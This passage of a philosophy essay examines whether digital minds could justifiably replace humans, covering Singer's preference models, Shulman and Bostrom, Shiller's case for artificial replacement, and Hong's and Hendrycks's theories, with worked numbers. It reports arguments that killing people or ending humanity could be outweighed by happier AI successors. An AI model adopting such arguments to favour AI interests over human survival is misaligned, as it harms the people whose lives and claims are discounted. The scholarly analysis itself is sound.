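The credit and debit models disagree about whether creating such minds could make up for killing a person. Suppose each mind has one wish, for fourteen stars, with a strength of 1. On the credit model, killing Ada lowers the total by 230, so creating 231 of these minds would more than make up for it. On the debit model, killing her lowers the total by 85, and creating even a trillion of them would add nothing to offset that loss.

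Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give digital minds wishes that people already respect, such as wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. The minds could also approve of having these wishes. A defender of the credit model could therefore not exclude them just by refusing to count silly wishes. McMahan's version of the model gives positive value only to desires that provide a reason to go on living, but designers could supply desires of that kind too.

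Designed preferences also remove much of the debit model's case against creating children. An ordinary child leaves some wishes unsatisfied, and if she grows up wanting children of her own, the problem passes to the next generation. A digital child could be designed to want only what she will get and to have no wish for children. If a woman's wish to be a parent has a strength of 30 and a digital child would fulfil it, creating the child raises the total from −30 to 0. Parenthood is therefore permissible under the model, but having a digital child is better than having a human one.

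It would also permit disposable persons. A digital translator might look forward to finishing a long novel on Friday and want her operator to switch her off afterwards. She has a future and cares about it, yet switching her off then would thwart none of her preferences. Her operator could run a new translator every week, much as Lockwood's company supplied new puppies. Singer cannot answer that she would want to live if she were calm and informed, because she is already both. Nor has anyone tampered with an earlier wish to live, because she never had one.

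Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively accept that giving an AI particular motivations is not wrong in general. Programmers have to give it some motivations, whereas parents can leave a child's to nature. But they also think that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard, and that designers should try not to make minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. The translator is not miserable, so the second rule would not help her. Anyone who thinks her operator wrongs her must appeal to something other than her preferences, such as McMahan's idea that she has an interest in the good years she could have had.

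A successor might cancel a digital person's debits if it is a copy of her. Suppose Ada is a digital person whose operator saves a copy of her every night. If he deletes the running program and starts last night's copy, the copy has Ada's memories and wants almost everything she wanted. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival. If starting the saved copy counts as such a move, Ada survives and goes on to satisfy her own preferences, apart from any she formed that day.

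This is less clear if the original and the copy have both been running. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, compares deleting one of many identical copies to closing a spare browser tab, but thinks more is lost as the copies build up separate memories. That seems right about what the world loses, but it is harder to believe about a copy who wants to go on living herself and takes no comfort from the others.

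Replacing a digital person with a newer model is an ordinary case of replacement. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead operators to erase "obsolete" minds often and run more productive ones on the same hardware. Suppose that each erased person leaves a debit of 100, as Ada would, and that an operator upgrades every month. The upgrades on one computer then add 1,200 to the debits each year, however satisfied the newest model is. The debit model therefore makes frequent replacement hard to justify when digital persons want to live.

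### Three routes to a digital population

Digital persons could replace humans in three ways, which the views treat differently. People could kill human beings to free resources, create digital persons first and then weigh everyone's claims, or have fewer children until few or no humans were left.

| View | Killing humans to make room | Creating digital persons first | Having fewer human children |
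|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model | Right if the successors satisfy enough preferences | Good to create them; their claims may then outweigh human ones | Good if digital persons satisfy more |
| Pure ledger | Successors earn no credit, so only human debits matter | Wrong to create wants that will go unmet, but those wants count once they exist | Usually good, with or without successors |
| Two-value theory | Right if there are enough happy successors | Good to create happy ones; their wants and happiness then both count | Good if the successors' happiness outweighs the wishes it thwarts |
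| Hedonistic total view | Right if it adds happiness | Good; resources should then go where they produce most happiness | Good if it adds happiness |
| Prior existence view | Wrong | No reason to create them, but they count fully once they exist | No reason to do it for the successors' sake |
| Constraint against killing | Forbidden, except perhaps in extreme conditions | Killing remains forbidden, but giving up resources may be right | Not forbidden |

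Large numbers make the most difference to the two-value theory, because it is meant to protect persons and also gives credit for happy lives. At a rate of 50 units of happiness to one of frustration, no number of ordinary human successors could make up for killing Ada. But a digital person with 500 units of happiness and no frustrated wishes adds the full 500 whatever the rate. Ten of them would make up for killing Ada at a rate of 50, and 171 would at a rate of 1,000.

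Reaching those numbers would take little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human being for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, the energy for Ada's remaining forty years would support sixty digital lives of eighty years each, with 30,000 units of happiness between them. If nobody could find the energy elsewhere, the two-value theory would favour killing her unless each unit of frustration outweighed about 350 units of happiness. The hedonistic total view would favour killing her by a wide margin, since it compares 30,000 units with her 300.

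### Creating the successors first

On the ledger, it is wrong to create minds whose wants will conflict with those of human beings. But as the case of Bea showed, those wants count fully once the minds exist, and digital copying makes this weakness much easier to exploit. Suppose that a company makes 86 copies of a mind that wants the electricity now supplying Ada's house, and each copy's want has a strength of 1. The company does wrong on the ledger by making the copies. Once they exist, however, leaving Ada alone produces a debit of 86 in unsatisfied wants, while killing her produces a debit of 85.

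A single mind with one enormously strong preference might have the same effect, but only if we can compare the strength of that preference with the strength of Ada's. In the standard theory of rational choice, the numbers that represent someone's preferences show only how much she wants one thing compared with another. Multiplying all of them by a million changes none of her choices. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that comparing different minds requires a further assumption. One option is to give every mind an equal say, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as Ada. We can add up the entries in the ledger only if their strengths are comparable, and Singer does not explain how to compare them for minds very unlike ours.

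Conflicts would arise even without killing. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. If the digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans, because the same money might buy a digital mind a year of life and a human only a day. A constraint against killing would not resolve these conflicts, since a government that cuts a payment does not kill anyone in the relevant sense.

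The prior existence view also no longer helps once super-beneficiaries exist. It would even count the gains from running them faster, because those gains go to beings who already exist.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar concluded that we have reason not to create such beings in the first place. Bostrom and Shulman make the milder recommendation that we prefer minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. The debit model is a good guide here, because minds that want what humans need will leave debits whichever side wins, while minds that are easily satisfied will leave none.

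Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer.

Critics have attacked such concessions from both sides. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest essay in AI Frontiers, objects that the AIs would get the cosmos while humans lived in a terrarium. It adds that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the human share, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly side with the AIs. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review of three books, objects instead that the books argue for much greater moral consideration for animals and AI systems but draw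 only modest conclusions. It suggests that their own arguments may support giving humanity a far lower priority.

The worry about what utilitarians would choose fits Singer's recent views. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about aliens who come to Earth, may do away with humanity, and could be happier here than humans are. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. He first assumed that the aliens were wise and gave human interests full weight, but he kept his answer when Cowen asked him to suppose only that they were happier. He said he owed no loyalty to his species over the general good, although he would not know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness.

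The aliens already exist, so this is not replacement in the strict sense, and someone who held the prior existence view could count their happiness too. Singer's answer depends on his move to hedonism. Under the debit model, the aliens' extra happiness would count for nothing, and all that would matter is whose unsatisfied wants were greater. Singer would presumably say the same about digital minds as about the aliens, since AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals, and perhaps closer to that of most humans.

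### Letting humanity dwindle

Humanity could also disappear without anyone being killed. In a 2010 essay quoted by the National Catholic Register, Singer imagined everyone agreeing to be sterilised. This would relieve living people of their guilt about the future and make no one worse off, because no one else would exist. *Peter Singer*, in First Things, quotes a passage in which he nevertheless judged it wrong to choose a universe without sentient life, since he thought most people's lives were worth living and expected later ones to contain less suffering. That reason no longer counts against letting humanity end if digital persons will live good lives in place of the missing humans.

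Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that this would be a good thing to do. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, and that we can leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody could fulfil. His argument then runs as follows:

1. We should make life much better for those who come after us whenever this costs us comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
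2. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are finite, so those that support future humans could do more good by supporting artificial creatures.
4. We could make the change at little cost to people now living.
5. We should therefore bring about the extinction of humanity and use the resources to create and sustain artificial creatures. (This is his Artificial Replacement Thesis.)

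Shiller's thesis excludes force and suicide. Each generation could have artificial children instead of human ones, or could be much smaller than the last. He does not think the last humans need be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, not that anyone must give up having natural children.

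Shiller supports the first premise by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when this would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Someone might accept this principle but reject Shiller's, arguing that making lives worse is different from failing to make them better. Shiller replies that when our choices determine who will exist, we choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, without making any particular future person's life worse. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if good effects could not offset them.

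This argument avoids McMahan's objection to Singer's use of Parfit, because Shiller can compare one human child with one happier artificial child, just as Parfit's second woman can compare two possible children. He doesn't also need to claim that extra lives add value unless he wants the artificial population to be larger than the human one.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are good for someone, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the best amount of misery. The second is that medicine might perfect human beings instead. Shiller thinks designing new minds will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures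 could differ from one another far more than humans do, that creating worse-off beings for the sake of variety may be unfair, and that small communities of humans could survive in any case.

He says the most natural ways to reject his conclusion are to deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had, to find something irreplaceable in human beings, or to hold that we owe little to future generations. The prior existence view is a form of the third. The constraint against killing gives no reason to reject the conclusion, because no one is killed.

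Singer's debit model also gives little reason to oppose replacing humanity with digital persons. It counts against cutting short the lives of existing persons, but Shiller's plan doesn't do that. The model also implies that fewer human births would usually be better, even if no successors followed. A philosopher could therefore think that humanity should be replaced while holding that no individual person is replaceable.

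Beckstead, Singer and Wage wrote that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations. If digital generations are an acceptable substitute, Shiller's plan avoids the worst part of extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes this concern for the number of flourishing lives from the view that humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. Only people who hold something like the second view have a reason to object when happy successors of another kind take over.

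### The wish that humanity should continue

Many living people want there to be human beings long after their own deaths. If humanity dies out, this wish is a debit on the ledger, because the preference already exists and Singer's rule covers more than people's wishes about their own lives. A preference utilitarian therefore cannot follow Shiller in treating attachment to our species mainly as a bias, like favouring one's own race. Frustrating the wish is part of the burden on living people, and the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when that burden is small.

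The 2025 blog post *why i am not a successionist* opposes replacement because of such a preference, in this case for one's own kind. It compares this to preferring one's family to strangers with similar traits, and does not claim that a correct theory of value would require biological humans. The post traces the preference to biology and keeps it anyway, so requiring preferences to be informed would not necessarily remove it.

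But enough later births would still outweigh this preference on the ledger. The contrary preference of people who would rather have digital descendants also counts.

Shiller's small human communities could satisfy much of the wish for humanity to survive while adding few debits. Suppose that eight billion people each have this wish with a strength of 1, and that a community of 100,000 would satisfy them. If each member leaves frustrated preferences with a strength of 10, each generation adds a million to the debits, and it would take 8,000 generations to reach the eight billion that extinction would leave. On these figures, the debit model favours keeping a small human population for a very long time. That would not satisfy people who want their own family line to continue or their city to stay full of human life.

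Designers could also give digital minds preferences that favor humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of contented digital minds who want to protect the human population. Under the debit model, a billion copies that each wanted humans to survive would add a billion debits to extinction, just as copies that wanted human resources would add debits to leaving humans alone. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether humanity should survive, since its answer would depend on which preferences designers chose to install, even if nothing about human beings had changed.

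All this assumes that a wish still counts after the person who had it has died. Singer told Cowen that Hare thought it did, so that if an ancient Roman's tombstone asked for an oil lamp to burn there for ever, a passer-by had some reason to light one. Singer was never fully convinced, and as a hedonist he now thinks that the only reason to respect the wishes of the dead is to reassure the living. On that view, the wish for humanity to continue would matter only through its effects on how people feel. Bostrom and Shulman, however, think it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's share of resources.

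### Fairness to groups and ties to the past

In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*), Hong (2024) tries to find a reason to keep humanity that does not depend on anyone's preferences, using a theory that counts only well-being. Suppose that exchanging one happy human for ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being, always makes the world better. If we repeat the exchange often enough, no humans are left. Theories that maximise total or average well-being imply that every exchange is an improvement. So do theories that give extra weight to the worse-off, because ten very happy newcomers still add more than one human did.

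Hong's alternative gives extra weight to worse-off *groups*. The more well-being a group already has, the less value a further unit adds. Hong motivates this by fairness and diversity, using cases such as offering a job to one of two equally well-off candidates because that person's group has been marginalised, or saving the last polar bears instead of building a shopping mall. Spreading well-being across different groups produces more value than concentrating it in one, but the theory does not treat diversity as a separate good.

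In one version, the value of a world is the square root of the digital group's total well-being plus the square root of the human group's. If digital minds use resources a thousand times more efficiently than humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If a logarithm replaces the square root, the best division gives humans half. Giving humans nothing is never best in either version.

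The square-root version only just rules out replacement, however. If there are 100 units of resources and each yields either one unit of human well-being or 1,000 of digital well-being, the best division scores about 316.4, while giving everything to digital minds scores about 316.2. Humanity's survival raises the score by only about 0.05%, so a small practical advantage of replacement would outweigh it.

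The theory also has to stop people from creating value by splitting groups. Two groups with 500 units each would score 44.7, compared with 31.6 for one group of 1,000. Hong therefore holds that we cannot compare populations that contain different groups, so creating the first digital minds makes the world neither better nor worse. Hong admits the awkward result that forming a new group through oppression would not make the world worse either. The theory protects the human group but not its members, because replacing Ada with a happier human being would raise the group's total.

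Hendrycks (2026) gives weight to relationships and shared history instead. On his view, an agent should multiply each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected with the agent, and add up the results. A being is connected with a community by carrying part of the community's distinctive pattern of memories, laws, relationships and projects. Beings that carry the same part divide the credit for it. A hundred trillion AIs that share only generic knowledge with us would therefore not count a hundred trillion times.

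Suppose, using invented figures, that humans carry a community's whole pattern and have an average well-being of 100, which gives a score of 100. AIs that carry only a tenth of the pattern then replace them. However many AIs there are, together they hold a tenth of the credit, so their score is a tenth of their average well-being. If their lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, the score is 0.1. This blocks the version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which a vast number of AIs with lives barely worth living is better than a flourishing humanity.

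The formula does not block replacement by super-beneficiaries. The AIs in the example would score higher than the humans if each had a well-being above 1,000. Hendrycks could say that truly alien minds would carry none of the pattern and so count for nothing, but minds trained on human writing would surely carry some of it. His proposal that AIs should join society gradually, through particular roles and lasting relationships, would also increase their share of the pattern. The better they fitted in, the less well-being they would need for the formula to favour replacing everyone else.
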